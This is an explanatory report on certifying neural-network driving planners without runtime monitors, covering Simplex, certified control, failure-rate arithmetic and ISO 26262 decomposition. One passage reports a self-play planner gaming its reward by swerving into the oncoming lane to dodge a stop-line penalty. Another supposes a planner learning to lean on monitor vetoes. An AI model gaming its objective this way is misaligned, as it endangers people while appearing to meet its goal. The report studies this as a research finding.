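# Certifying autonomous vehicle planners whose safety comes from training rather than runtime monitors

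## Trained planners, runtime monitors and certification

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task. SAE International, the engineering body that defines the industry's levels of driving automation, uses the term only for Levels 3 to 5. At lower levels the system only assists, and a human driver stays responsible throughout. An ADS normally works only inside its operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its developer built it for.

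The planner is the part of the system that chooses the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. Many planners are now neural networks, and these avoid collisions mostly through what they learned in training. A developer can add a runtime monitor, a second onboard component that checks the planner's output while the car drives and can veto or replace it. Some developers would rather not use one. Without a monitor, the planner is much harder to certify, because all the evidence that it is safe must come from training and testing before the car goes into service.

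### Sensing, planning and control

*AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), published by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental transport policy body, divides moment-to-moment driving into perception, planning and control. Perception uses raw input from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) to locate the car, identify lanes and objects, and predict where other road users will go. Planning uses this information to choose a behaviour, such as yielding or changing lane, and then sets a path and the speeds along it. Control operates the steering, throttle and brakes so that the car follows the path.

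For years developers built perception and planning as separate programs, each with its own clear objective, and after a failure engineers could usually tell which one had caused it. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how information gets lost between these programs. A perception program can score well at detecting objects and still drop details that the planner needs.

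An end-to-end system merges the stages into one neural network, or a chain of networks trained together, that turns sensor data into a driving path. Training uses errors in the final path to adjust every earlier part of the system. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies building such systems. As Guan and colleagues point out, many of these systems still keep internal maps of lanes, objects and free space, and most recent research systems output a trajectory (a row of points the car should pass through). A separate monitor can test a trajectory for collisions, whereas a steering command alone is hard to judge.

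In an end-to-end system, the planner is not a separate program, so "planner" refers to the function of producing the path, wherever in the network that happens. An assessor cannot approve the planning without also assessing perception, because a bad path may come from a speed misjudged several layers earlier.

### How a planner learns

The older method is imitation. Developers record human driving and train a network to output the path the human took, given the sensor data from the same drive. Logs of ordinary driving are plentiful, so the method scales well, but they mostly contain situations that competent drivers get into. A small error puts the car in a slightly unusual position, where the network has fewer examples to draw on, so the next error tends to be larger. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) gives the example of an imitation-trained planner that failed to slow down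 and steer around a car braking to a stop ahead, because the moments before such a stop are rare in the training data. The training objective, in its simplest form, also measures only distance from the human's path, so it penalises a metre of deviation towards the oncoming lane no more than a metre towards an empty shoulder.

The other method is trial and error, known as reinforcement learning, in a closed-loop simulation. Closed-loop means that the simulated world reacts: if the car brakes, the car behind it brakes too. (In a replay of recorded traffic the other cars carry on regardless.) Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained planners this way on a map of Tartu, Estonia. They placed 32 vehicles, most of them moving, in a 200-metre square of the city, with the same network driving all the moving ones, an arrangement called self-play.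 A vehicle earned 0.25 points for each waypoint it reached. For hitting another vehicle it received

−C × (1 + 0.1v),

where v is its speed in metres per second and C is a weight between 0 and 1. At the full weight and 10 metres per second a collision costs 2 points, which wipes out eight waypoints. This is a safety penalty: a negative term in the training objective, or a constraint on it, that discourages unsafe behaviour. The training algorithm shifts the network towards actions that bring higher totals, and no human example enters into it. One of the two networks went through 630 years' worth of driving in 8 to 10 days on a single graphics processor.

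Planners trained by trial and error can drive well, at least in simulation. *TerraZero* (2026) reports that a planner trained only by self-play outscored the best dedicated planners on a standard closed-loop benchmark. But training rewards what the designers specified, which may differ from what they intended. Sisask and colleagues reviewed 110 red-light violations and found that in about 16% of them the car had swung into the oncoming lane to avoid the stop line. Their simulator penalised crossing the line, which covered only the car's own side of the road. They also consider their planners' collision rates still too high for real traffic. Even an excellent record in simulation does not show how well a planner's behaviour will transfer to real roads.

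### One turn, with and without a monitor

An unprotected turn crosses oncoming traffic with no green arrow to hold that traffic back. In countries that drive on the right, it is a left turn. Guan and colleagues use this manoeuvre to show that planning is hard because a car may reasonably wait, creep forward or go, depending on small cues.

Suppose an oncoming car is 70 metres from a junction and travelling at 50 km/h. It will arrive in about 5 seconds, but the turning car needs 5.5 seconds to get clear, so it should wait. Low sun has degraded the camera image, however, and the planner's network estimates the oncoming car's speed at 40 km/h. At that speed the gap would be 6.3 seconds, so the planner outputs a path that makes the turn.

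In a car with a monitor, the monitor checks that path before it reaches the controls. It uses its own speed measurement, for example from radar, to project where both vehicles will be if the car follows the path. The projections overlap, so the monitor rejects the path and substitutes one that holds the car at the line. This takes a fraction of a second, and the passenger notices at most a slightly longer wait.

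In a car without a runtime monitor, the path goes straight to the controls and the car sets off. It may still avoid a crash, because the planner recomputes its path several times a second and may brake halfway through the turn as the other car gets closer, and the other driver may brake too. But every correction the car itself makes comes from the same network, using images from the same dazzled camera.

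In the example, the monitor rejected the path only because it measured the speed itself. If it had used the planner's estimate, it would have calculated the same 6.3 seconds and let the path through. A monitor is independent when its failures and the planner's have no common causes, whether in the sensors, the data, the model or the developers' assumptions. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo calls this layer independent but also AI-based, so it is unclear how many causes of failure it shares with the planner.

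Adding a runtime layer does not make a weak planner safe either. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested such a layer on an unchanged planner. The layer follows the best path that passes its checks, or a backup along the centre of the route if none passes, and it also limits speed and adds braking. Over 220 simulated routes, collisions fell from 117 to 97, or by about a sixth, even though the layer does more than veto paths. The research planner had so many collisions to begin with that this result is a poor guide to what a monitor would add to a mature system, but the remaining 97 collisions show that a check can miss a great deal.

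### Safeguards that are not planner monitors

A car with no planner monitor still has other protections, but it is easy to overestimate what they cover. The turn example is a good test of this because nothing has broken in it.

Hardware diagnostics look for a dead camera, a failing processor or a loss of brake pressure. Here the camera is working but has produced a poor image, so the diagnostics will report no fault unless they also check image quality. The car probably also has a fallback stop, which regulators call a minimum risk manoeuvre. When the system detects a fault or leaves its ODD, it brings the car to a halt somewhere reasonably safe. But something has to trigger that stop, and a planner that has misjudged a gap with high confidence will not trigger it.

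Remote assistance connects a car to a person over a data link. DSHR's Blog (2026) quotes a filing in which Tesla told California's utilities regulator that it employs remote operators in Austin and the Bay Area, in addition to the drivers in its cars. Remote operators can help a car that is stuck behind a delivery van, but they are badly placed to veto a turn that will be over in five seconds.

Fleet data collection, a form of in-service monitoring, works on a longer timescale still. Developers and authorities gather reports from cars after approval, find patterns and fix the underlying problems in the next software release. This may well prevent a bad turn from being repeated, but it does not intervene when the car first makes one.

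News reports add to the confusion because they usually use "safety monitor" to mean a person. In The Drive's *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin Without Safety Monitors* (2026), "without monitors" meant that the employees had moved from the robotaxis into chase cars behind them.

Automatic emergency braking is a borderline case of a runtime monitor. Guan and colleagues list it among runtime filters, and a separate braking system that can override the planner's path serves partly as a monitor. Certification is harder when the car has no such system, or when its developer does not rely on it in the safety case.

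### What it means to certify a planner

Governments have traditionally regulated cars and drivers separately, requiring cars to meet technical standards and drivers to pass a test. The International Transport Forum observes that an ADS combines the two in one product, so neither procedure fits it well.

There are two main legal routes for certifying the vehicle itself. Under self-certification, the American system, the manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet the federal standards, and the authority can investigate and order recalls afterwards. Under type approval, which the European Union uses, a government authority must approve a vehicle type before it can be sold. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) also publish voluntary standards. One of these, ISO 26262, covers faults in vehicle electronics and grades functions by Automotive Safety Integrity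 Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. Functions labelled QM have no ASIL requirements.

Engineers mostly can't test a planner on a bench as they would a brake, because no complete list exists of the situations it might meet. Developers therefore write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An assessor can then challenge the argument as well as check the measurements. The International Transport Forum adds that learning software may change after approval and no longer be what the authority approved. A developer can avoid most of this problem by freezing the network between releases, though each release is then a new planner whose safety the developer must defend.

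The central question is whether evidence gathered before deployment, such as training records, simulation results, mathematical proofs, track tests and road tests with a person ready to take over, can support the whole claim that the planner's decisions are safe. It must support the whole claim because nothing in the car will catch a bad decision later. Because the claim concerns decisions, it excludes burst tyres and failed processors, but in an end-to-end system it includes the misread speed that led to a decision. The industry disagrees on whether such evidence is enough. Waymo told Axios that pure end-to-end systems do not meet its safety bar, while Tesla's *Article 39*, on a driver-assistance system, lists collision avoidance among the "natural emergent properties" of learning.

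### A target for the turn

An argument that a planner is "safe enough" needs a numerical limit on its failure rate, which is how often, per hour or per mile, it causes a defined unsafe event. For illustration, the limit here is one fatal at-fault collision in 10 million hours of driving. If the car makes its unprotected turn once an hour and that turn may use up the entire allowance, the planner can make at most one fatal error in 10 million turns. In a real safety case, lane changes, pedestrian crossings and everything else would also need shares of the allowance, leaving less for the turn.

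For comparison with human drivers, the *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), puts the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. Converting this to deaths per hour requires an average speed. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *American Driving Survey*, the average driver in 2024 covered 31.1 miles a day in 60.4 minutes.

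- 31.1 miles in 60.4 minutes is about 30.9 miles per hour.
- At that speed, 100 million miles take about 3.24 million hours.
- 3.24 million hours divided by 1.10 deaths gives one death in about 2.9 million hours.

So the target is about 3.4 times stricter than the human death rate. The newest estimate, from NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026), is 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles for the first quarter of 2026. That would lower the factor to 3.1, but first quarters tend to run low. The assumed speed matters more. At a city average of 20 miles per hour, with the same death rate per mile, the factor falls to 2.2.

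The two sides of the comparison also measure different things. The human figure counts deaths, and one collision may cause several. It also includes collisions in which no driver was at fault. Both differences inflate it, so the target is less strict than 3.4 suggests. The human average also includes drunk drivers, old cars and roads that a robotaxi may never use. The International Transport Forum lists several such mismatches and concludes that doubt about the human baseline is a reason to set a stricter target. It adds that a better average can hide a shift in risk from one group to another, for instance from car occupants to children on foot.

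Waymo's 200 million driverless miles amount to about 6.5 million hours at the survey's average speed, or 10 million hours at 20 miles per hour.

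## What an independent monitor contributes and what must replace it

A developer who has to show that a planner causes at most one fatal collision in 10 million hours can try to prove that figure directly, or can divide the job between the planner and a monitor. Aircraft engineers have long divided it this way. On the Boeing 777, a complex controller gets the best performance from the aircraft, while a second controller, built on the control laws of the older 747, keeps it within limits that engineers already understood. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to introduce runtime monitors for cars, then explains why monitoring is harder for cars.

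### Simplex

Simplex, a design that the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered, puts two controllers in one machine. One, which may be a neural network, performs well but is too complex to verify. The other is simple and conservative, so engineers can prove how it behaves. A switching rule determines which one is in control.

The rule uses two sets of states. The safe region contains the states that are within the machine's operating limits and involve no collision or other harm. The recovery region is a smaller set of states from which the simple controller can regain control without leaving the safe region. The complex controller runs until the machine reaches the edge of the recovery region, and then the simple one takes over.

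Suppose a car is heading for a stopped lorry at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. The simple controller needs half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, so to stop it needs

13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² / (2 × 6) ≈ 23 metres.

The monitor takes over at a gap of 23 metres, whatever the neural planner proposes. At 18 metres the car would not yet have hit anything, but the simple controller could no longer prevent a collision, so a rule that waited for obvious danger would act too late.

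The safety proof covers only the simple controller and the switch, so a developer can retrain the planner without redoing the proof.

### Doer/checker and the perception problem

In a doer/checker design, the doer component proposes an action and the checker component accepts or rejects it. The checker doesn't have to be able to drive, because a rejection can trigger a stop that the engineers prepared in advance. The monitor in the unprotected turn worked this way. Safety engineers like this design because they can concentrate their most rigorous work on the checker, and ISO 26262 lets developers split an integrity requirement between components under certain conditions.

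Both designs assume that the controller is the part most likely to be wrong. But Jackson and colleagues point out that in a car, interpreting the sensor data is more complicated and more error-prone than control. Standard Simplex designs interpret the data once, before it reaches either controller, so a misread speed, as in the turn example, would give the verified controller wrong data too.

Jackson and colleagues concluded that giving the monitor a simple perception system of its own would not work, because a monitor needs three properties that conflict with one another. It must be small enough to prove correct (verifiable), step in only when the planner's action is actually unsafe (tolerant), and prevent collisions across the usual range of conditions rather than just make them less severe (sensitive).

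It is hard to build a monitor that is simple enough to verify, responds to real hazards and doesn't brake unnecessarily. In snow, a simple lidar monitor that ignores sparse reflections may miss a motorcycle, and one that reacts to them will brake for snowflakes. Software that can tell snow from a motorcycle solves both problems but is hard to verify. Automatic emergency braking is simple and rarely brakes unnecessarily, but it may brake too late. Responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of explicit rules about safe distances and right of way, can respond to real hazards without braking unnecessarily, but it relies on the car's full perception system, which nobody can yet verify.

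### Certified control

Jackson and colleagues propose making the planner supply evidence that its path is safe, so that the monitor only has to check the evidence. Checking a solution is often far easier than finding one, just as a completed sudoku takes a minute to check however long it took to solve.

With each proposed action, the planner sends the monitor a certificate containing the action, selected sensor readings and, optionally, an interpretation such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. Each sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the planner can choose which readings to send but cannot invent them.

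Take a certificate for continuing straight ahead. A lidar reading shows that a laser beam travelled unobstructed to the point where it bounced back. The planner selects readings that cover the lane ahead, leaving out those it attributes to snow, and the monitor checks three things:

- Distance: every reading lies at least a stopping distance away.
- Spread: the readings reach across the lane and from bottom to top.
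- Density: no gap between neighbouring readings is larger than a set size.

If all three hold, no object wider and taller than the permitted gaps can be standing within the stopping distance. If the planner mistakes a real obstacle for snow and discards the obstacle's reflections, this leaves a hole in the coverage and the density check fails. In tests on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as fallen branches, the monitor accepted the path through the confetti and rejected the one into the cables.

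The monitor was 32 lines of code, which the researchers proved correct by hand. They compare this with the controller's 2,162 lines, although 2,064 of those belong to two general-purpose libraries and only 98 generate the certificate. A neural planner is far larger than either, so a monitor could save more verification work in a real car than the experiment suggests.

The guarantee depends on working sensors, and a tall, thin pole can fit between the lidar readings. A paper bag and a falling rock can look identical, so the car may brake for the bag. A planner that fails to assemble a good certificate also causes an intervention, even if its path was safe. The lidar certificate covers only the space ahead. For the unprotected turn, the planner would also need to prove the oncoming car's distance and speed, perhaps with signed radar readings. Jackson and colleagues suggest adding the responsibility-sensitive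 rules for crossing traffic but did not build such a certificate.

End-to-end systems fit this scheme poorly. Jackson and colleagues assume a planner whose design follows a logical argument, so it produces evidence as it works, whereas an end-to-end network may output only a path. A separate program could perhaps collect the evidence afterwards, since the check is the same regardless of how the readings were selected. That would help less in a car without lidar, because a camera image does not directly prove that a stretch of road is empty. An earlier version of the paper, *Certified Control* by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, reports camera-based certificates in simulation and on the model car, but only for lane lines, a narrower problem.

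### What Synergistic Simplex tested

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on the kind of monitor that Jackson and colleagues rejected, one with its own simple perception. Its predecessor, Perception Simplex, detects obstacles from lidar by geometry, without any learning. It is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Distant obstacles have to be taller, which sets a maximum speed at which the car can stop for anything the monitor is sure to detect. When the planner misses such an obstacle, the monitor brings the car to a full stop. It knows nothing about lanes, however, so it also stops for obstacles that the car would have passed safely.

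Synergistic Simplex lets the planner and the monitor exchange information. If a path fails the check, the monitor sends the planner the constraint that the path violated and requests another path. The monitor brakes only if the new path fails too. The car therefore executes either a path that passed the check or the monitor's own braking, and the paper proves that this is always safe under three assumptions. The check must never approve an unsafe action. Braking must always be available and must leave the car in a state where braking is still available. The car must stay within the conditions for which engineers established the first two assumptions.

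The monitor uses the planner's lane detection to judge whether an obstacle is in the car's own lane. Bansal and colleagues write that certification standards normally prohibit a safety layer from using unverified learned outputs, but argue that this use is acceptable if lane detection and obstacle detection do not feed into each other. The monitor still may not use anything that feeds into obstacle detection, because one fault there could corrupt both the planner and the monitor.

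The researchers tested the lane exchange in CARLA, a driving simulator, on empty roads in clear daylight, with ten runs for each arrangement. To imitate a planner that fails to detect an obstacle, they recorded its actions on a clear road and replayed them with an obstacle added. When the obstacle stood in the car's lane, the planner alone crashed every time. Neither monitored version crashed, but both stopped and never finished the route. When the obstacle stood in a neighbouring lane, no version crashed, but Perception Simplex completed only one of its ten runs. With the lane information, it completed seven. A separate experiment in the nuPlan simulator tested the request for a new path, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

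These results support Jackson and colleagues' warning that a simple monitor will brake too often, and they suggest that a little information from the planner can fix much of that. They are much weaker evidence of how many real errors such a monitor would catch, because the researchers chose the fault themselves and their guarantee holds only under limited conditions. It assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away from the car, so it does not cover an oncoming car at a junction.

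The paper's definition of independence is also weaker than the one that matters here. It counts lane detection as independent of obstacle detection if neither uses the other's output, even if both use the same camera image and early network layers. Low sun could then degrade both at once, and the monitor would be using a bad lane estimate.

The paper has formulas for a double failure of this kind, and treats it as outside the guarantee. Let the lane fault cause an unsafe action with probability f₁, the obstacle fault with probability f₂, and let the lane fault corrupt the monitor with probability f₃. For illustration, take f₁ = 0.2 and f₂ = f₃ = 0.5:

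- no monitor: f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ = 0.6
- Perception Simplex: f₁ = 0.2
- Synergistic Simplex: f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ = 0.4

With these numbers, sharing the lane data gives up half of the monitor's benefit in exchange for smoother driving.

### The arithmetic of independence

Suppose a planner makes a potentially fatal error once in 10,000 hours, and a monitor misses 1 such error in 1,000. If the monitor's misses have nothing to do with what caused the error, the combined rate is

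1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000,

or one in 10 million hours, which is the target.

Now suppose that 5 percent of the planner's errors come from a perception fault that also blinds the monitor, as low sun would if both relied on the same camera. The monitor catches none of these, and it still misses 1 in 1,000 of the rest:

1/10,000 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 1/1,000) ≈ 5.1 in a million hours.

The failure rate is then one in about 196,000 hours, or 51 times the target. A better monitor would hardly help. Even if it missed only the failures whose causes it shares with the planner, the rate would fall only from 5.1 to 5.0 per million hours, so the developer has to reduce those shared causes.

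| Share of errors that also blind the monitor | Combined rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 million hours |
| 0.1% | 1 in 5 million hours |
| 1% | 1 in 910,000 hours |
| 5% | 1 in 196,000 hours |

Even in the worst row the car is nearly 20 times safer than with the planner alone. A partly independent monitor is well worth having, but a developer can't multiply the two rates and put the result in a safety case.

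### What the evidence costs

Dividing the job is attractive mainly because modest claims need little testing. To demonstrate a given average interval between failures with 95 percent confidence, a test must run without failure for about three times that interval. Jackson and colleagues cite the same relationship in miles, with 275 million fatality-free miles needed to demonstrate the human rate of about one fatality per 100 million miles.

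Supporting the planner's claim of one error in 10,000 hours then takes about 30,000 hours of driving without an error. A hundred cars driving ten hours a day would cover that in a month. Supporting the monitor's claim takes about 3,000 planner errors, all caught by the monitor. Without a monitor, supporting the single claim of one error in 10 million hours takes about 30 million error-free hours, which the same hundred cars would need 82 years to drive. At 20 miles per hour, that is 600 million miles, three times Waymo's driverless total.

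A planner that errs once in 10,000 hours would take 30 million hours to produce the 3,000 errors needed to test the monitor, so testers have to inject errors artificially, as Bansal and colleagues did. Injected errors can show how well the monitor catches the kinds of errors the testers thought of, but because the testers chose the causes, they can't show what share of real errors have causes that would make the monitor fail too. Measuring that share directly would still require thousands of real errors.

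So the two modest claims depend on a third, that the planner and monitor share almost no causes of failure, and engineers have to argue for it mostly from the design. The argument is good if the monitor uses separate sensors and a physical check that involves no learning, and weaker if it is a second network written by another team. Jackson and colleagues note that an additional implementation adds less confidence than people often assume. Still, an assessor can examine wiring, sensors and training data now, without waiting for 30 million hours of operation.

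A monitor also reduces the testing needed for each new planner release. Jackson and colleagues observe that a change to the code invalidates the statistics gathered before it. If the monitor stays the same, the developer has to repeat only the 30,000-hour test and check that the new planner's errors are still of the kinds the monitor catches. Without a monitor, the developer has to establish the 30-million-hour claim again for every release, unless they can show that much of the old evidence still applies.

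### What training has to supply instead

With these numbers, removing the monitor means finding another factor of 1,000. The planner can make up some of that by learning to allow for its own errors. In the turn example, it estimated a speed of 50 km/h as 40. If it had learned that its estimates in low sun can be 20 percent too low, it would have allowed for 50 km/h and waited. This requires no second sensor, but the planner must recognise that the image is poor, and its training must have included enough poor images to teach it the size of the error.

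Alex Kendall, chief executive of the London end-to-end driving company Wayve, describes caution of this sort in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. He says Wayve's cars slow down in fog and creep forward at a junction until they can see round an obstruction, and he attributes this to training the network to predict how a scene will develop. His examples make the mechanism plausible, but a safety case would need to include how often the car fails to slow down in fog, which anecdotes cannot establish.

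A planner also can't easily learn caution about something its developers never thought of. A monitor that checks for solid objects within the stopping distance will brake for an overturned fairground ride even if nobody foresaw one. Without such a monitor, the developer has to show that the planner generalises to unfamiliar scenes before the car meets them.

### The case against monitors

False alarms may be the most serious objection. If a planner outputs ten paths a second, the monitor makes 36,000 checks an hour. Suppose it wrongly rejects one safe path in a million. The car then brakes needlessly about every 28 hours, or roughly 360 times for each real error by the planner. Most needless braking is harmless, but on a motorway it can cause a rear-end collision. To stay within one fatal collision in 10 million hours, fewer than one in 360,000 of these brakings could be fatal, even if nothing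 else used up any of the allowance. (Real false alarms would come in clusters, because successive paths are similar, so the figures are only a rough guide.)

Intervening also prevents developers from seeing whether the intervention was necessary. In Arm's *The Future of Autonomous Driving*, Silvius Rus, Wayve's head of software, recalls a test drive from London to Cambridge in which the car hesitated over a motorway lane change as another car approached fast from behind. The safety operator took over. Rus thinks the car may have been about to do the right thing, but no one can know. Automatic monitors create the same uncertainty, and developers have to rerun the scene in simulation to resolve it.

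Wayve objects mainly to rules. Its vice president of AI, Vijay Badrinarayanan, told Reuters that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" when something hard to predict happens, as Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026) reports. Rus explains that engineers write a rule, then another for its exceptions, and eventually have "a house of cards". This is a strong argument against driving by rules and against monitors that encode a large part of the traffic code. It is much weaker against a monitor that only compares the free space ahead with the stopping distance, since that check needs no list of situations. Even a simple monitor can respond badly in an unusual scene, though, because stopping is usually safe but not on a level crossing.

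Cost is another complaint. Kendall says that combining a rule-based system with a learned one can give "the worst of both worlds", or add expense and complexity. An independent monitor probably needs its own sensor and processor, and a developer who shares them with the planner to save money brings back the common-cause failures that the monitor was supposed to remove.

Finally, the planner may come to depend on the monitor. If the monitor is active during training in simulation, it prevents some of the collisions the planner would otherwise cause. The planner is never penalised for these, so it may learn that cutting into a tight gap leads only to a brief stop. Its own error rate then rises, perhaps well above the one in 10,000 hours in the calculation. Developers can avoid this by training without the monitor, or by penalising each veto as heavily as the collision it prevented. Either way,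 they should measure the planner's error rate with the monitor switched off.

### Borderline designs

Some components resemble monitors but can't intervene while the vehicle is driving. Waymo runs a learned Critic that reviews driving, on the road and in simulation, and flags poor behaviour. Waymo argues that without it the driving system would risk assessing itself. But the Critic reviews driving that has already happened, so it helps to improve the next release and can't veto a path. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds that the driving system, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same foundation model, a large network that Waymo adapts to each task. The Critic could therefore share the driving system's blind spots and miss the errors they cause.

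A safety layer inside the planner's network is another doubtful case. According to Claims Journal, Wayve's driving engine produces a "safety map" of the traffic around it and identifies safe paths. The map could help engineers understand a decision, and a separate program could use it to reject paths. But if the same network produces the map and the path, the misjudged speed in the turn example will appear in both. Because the layer is part of the planner, it cannot count as an independent check.

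Some developers might run a rule-based planner in parallel with the learned one, although a disagreement between them doesn't by itself show which is wrong. If disagreements are only recorded, the rule-based planner is a testing tool. If the car can switch to the rule-based planner, the arrangement resembles Simplex, but it has Simplex's guarantee only if engineers have verified that planner, the switch and the perception both depend on.

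### What developers claim and what their cars carry

Waymo is the clearest advocate of a separate check. It told Reuters in July 2026 that end-to-end models "aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale". Its cars carry cameras, lidar and radar, and it calls the onboard validation layer non-negotiable. Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends would also favour Waymo, which has years of testing and driving data that its rivals lack. That is a reason to ask for evidence, and Waymo has published little on whether the layer is independent of the planner. Its 2025 account describes one component, the World Decoder, that generates both the car's paths and the signals for validating them. If the validation layer depends on those signals, some faults will affect both the planner and the monitor. Neither of Waymo's two posts gives the layer's miss rate or how often it rejects a path.

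Wayve wants safety to come from the design of the learned system. Kendall says that the architecture must be functionally safe while remaining end-to-end, and that it must support a safety case about the car's behaviour. He does not claim that more data will be enough. The sensors vary by vehicle. The car Kendall took his interviewers out in used only cameras, and he says that cars built with partners also have radar and lidar. *Wayve's Embodied AI in Leonberg* (Dickmann, 2025) describes a development car with cameras all round, a front radar and no lidar. Dickmann was impressed by its driving in narrow German streets, but noted that there was no heavy rain, snow or low sun that morning.

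That car had a supervised driver-assistance system, and a person was responsible for stepping in. *Wayve and Uber launch autonomous rides in London* (Leggett, 2026) reports that Wayve's London rides with Uber were also supervised when they began in September 2026. In both cases a human provides the independent check, so the cars' safety record is weak evidence of how safe they would be without one. Future cars may have automatic checks as well. Computer Weekly's *Wayve gears up with end-to-end AI for autonomous vehicles* describes a package that combines Qualcomm's processor and active safety systems with Wayve's software. If those safety systems can override the planner by braking, they would serve partly as a monitor. Nissan plans to sell a van with Wayve's system in Japan but is still assessing the system, and its technology chief told Reuters that it is hard to see how the system makes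 decisions.

Tesla also uses an end-to-end system, with cameras as its only sensors. A separate program could still check the path, but it would depend on the same cameras, so the low sun in the turn example would affect it too.

NVIDIA supplies computing platforms to other developers. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Wayve's third-generation platform uses NVIDIA's Thor processor with a safety-certified operating system and a broader safety system called Halos. A certified operating system protects against computing faults but does not check whether a gap in traffic is long enough. The Israeli driver-assistance supplier Mobileye originated the responsibility-sensitive safety rules, so it is closer to Waymo than to Wayve on whether engineers should write down safety limits. Jackson and colleagues describe the check against those rules as the last phase of planning, not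 a separate component that an assessor could trust on its own. Neither a published set of rules nor a certified operating system shows which checks a particular production car runs on its planned path.

Independent experts are less partisan. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in autonomous vehicle safety, told Reuters that Wayve's way of handling unusual situations is one of several approaches that may succeed. He expects safe driverless deployment across the United States to take at least another decade and to need new inventions. Siddartha Khastgir, professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, thinks end-to-end systems should be quicker to develop and deploy, but would not call either approach safer.

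## What the vehicle safety standards require of a planner without a monitor

None of the main vehicle safety standards requires a runtime monitor for the planner. The oldest, ISO 26262, is much easier to meet with one, because the monitor takes on most of the safety requirements that the neural network would otherwise have to satisfy. The newer documents (ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800, ISO/TS 5083, UL 4600 and ISO/IEC TR 5469) mostly leave the choice to the developer, who then has to justify it. All six appear in a reading list that a UN working group on AI in vehicles compiled in April 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. The publishers sell the full texts of the ISO standards, so outsiders know them mainly from public scope and contents pages and from the accounts of engineers who use them.

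### The integrity level of a turn

To assign an ASIL, engineers rate each hazardous event that a malfunction could cause for severity (S0 to S3), exposure (how often the situation arises, E1 to E4), and controllability (how easily people can still prevent harm, C0 to C3). *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table that converts these ratings into an ASIL. When all three ratings are at least 1, the table is equivalent to adding them: 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

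A collision at 50 km/h during the unprotected turn can kill, so severity is 3. Cars turn across traffic on most journeys, so exposure is 4. Nobody in the car is ready to brake, and the oncoming driver may not have time to brake, so controllability is 3. The ratings add up to 10, which corresponds to ASIL D. With an attentive driver at the wheel, controllability might improve to 2, which would lower the level to ASIL C.

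An ASIL rating applies first to a safety goal, such as "never turn into a gap that is too short". Each requirement that engineers derive from the goal takes the same rating, and a requirement that serves several goals takes the highest of their ratings. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) calls this ASIL inheritance. Without a monitor, the planner therefore inherits ASIL D. In an end-to-end system, the whole network inherits it, from camera image to path, because the developer can't separate out a less critical part.

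### Splitting the requirement

A developer can lower the planner's level by ASIL decomposition, which divides one requirement between two redundant components. The rules are in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018). *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) lists the permitted splits, which for ASIL D are:

- ASIL C and ASIL A
- ASIL B and ASIL B
- ASIL D and QM

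The D and QM split, in which engineers develop the monitor to ASIL D and the planner to QM, suits a neural planner best. In the turn, the monitor measures the oncoming car's speed with its own radar and holds the autonomous car at the line. The monitor achieves the safety goal without the planner, so the goal no longer depends on how the planner was trained.

The split is valid only if each component could satisfy the original requirement alone and the two are sufficiently independent. A monitor that uses the planner's speed estimate meets neither condition. The monitor must also cover every requirement the developer wants to take off the planner. *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) gives the example of a monitor that checks paths only for collisions, and so accepts a path that exceeds the tyres' grip. With such a monitor, the planner's collision requirement drops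 to QM, but its requirement to stay within tyre grip keeps its original level.

Some proposals claim a larger reduction in the network's safety requirements than the rules allow. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) suggests pairing an AI component that performs an ASIL D function with a simpler monitor at, for example, ASIL B, plus a verified way of reaching a safe state. But if the monitor is ASIL B, the network must also meet ASIL B, which is still far above QM. If two neural planners shared the function at ASIL B each, both would face the difficulty of meeting that level. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) cites earlier work in which a vehicle checks the independence and diversity of redundant subsystems while it runs. That independence would be hard to show for two networks trained on the same driving logs.

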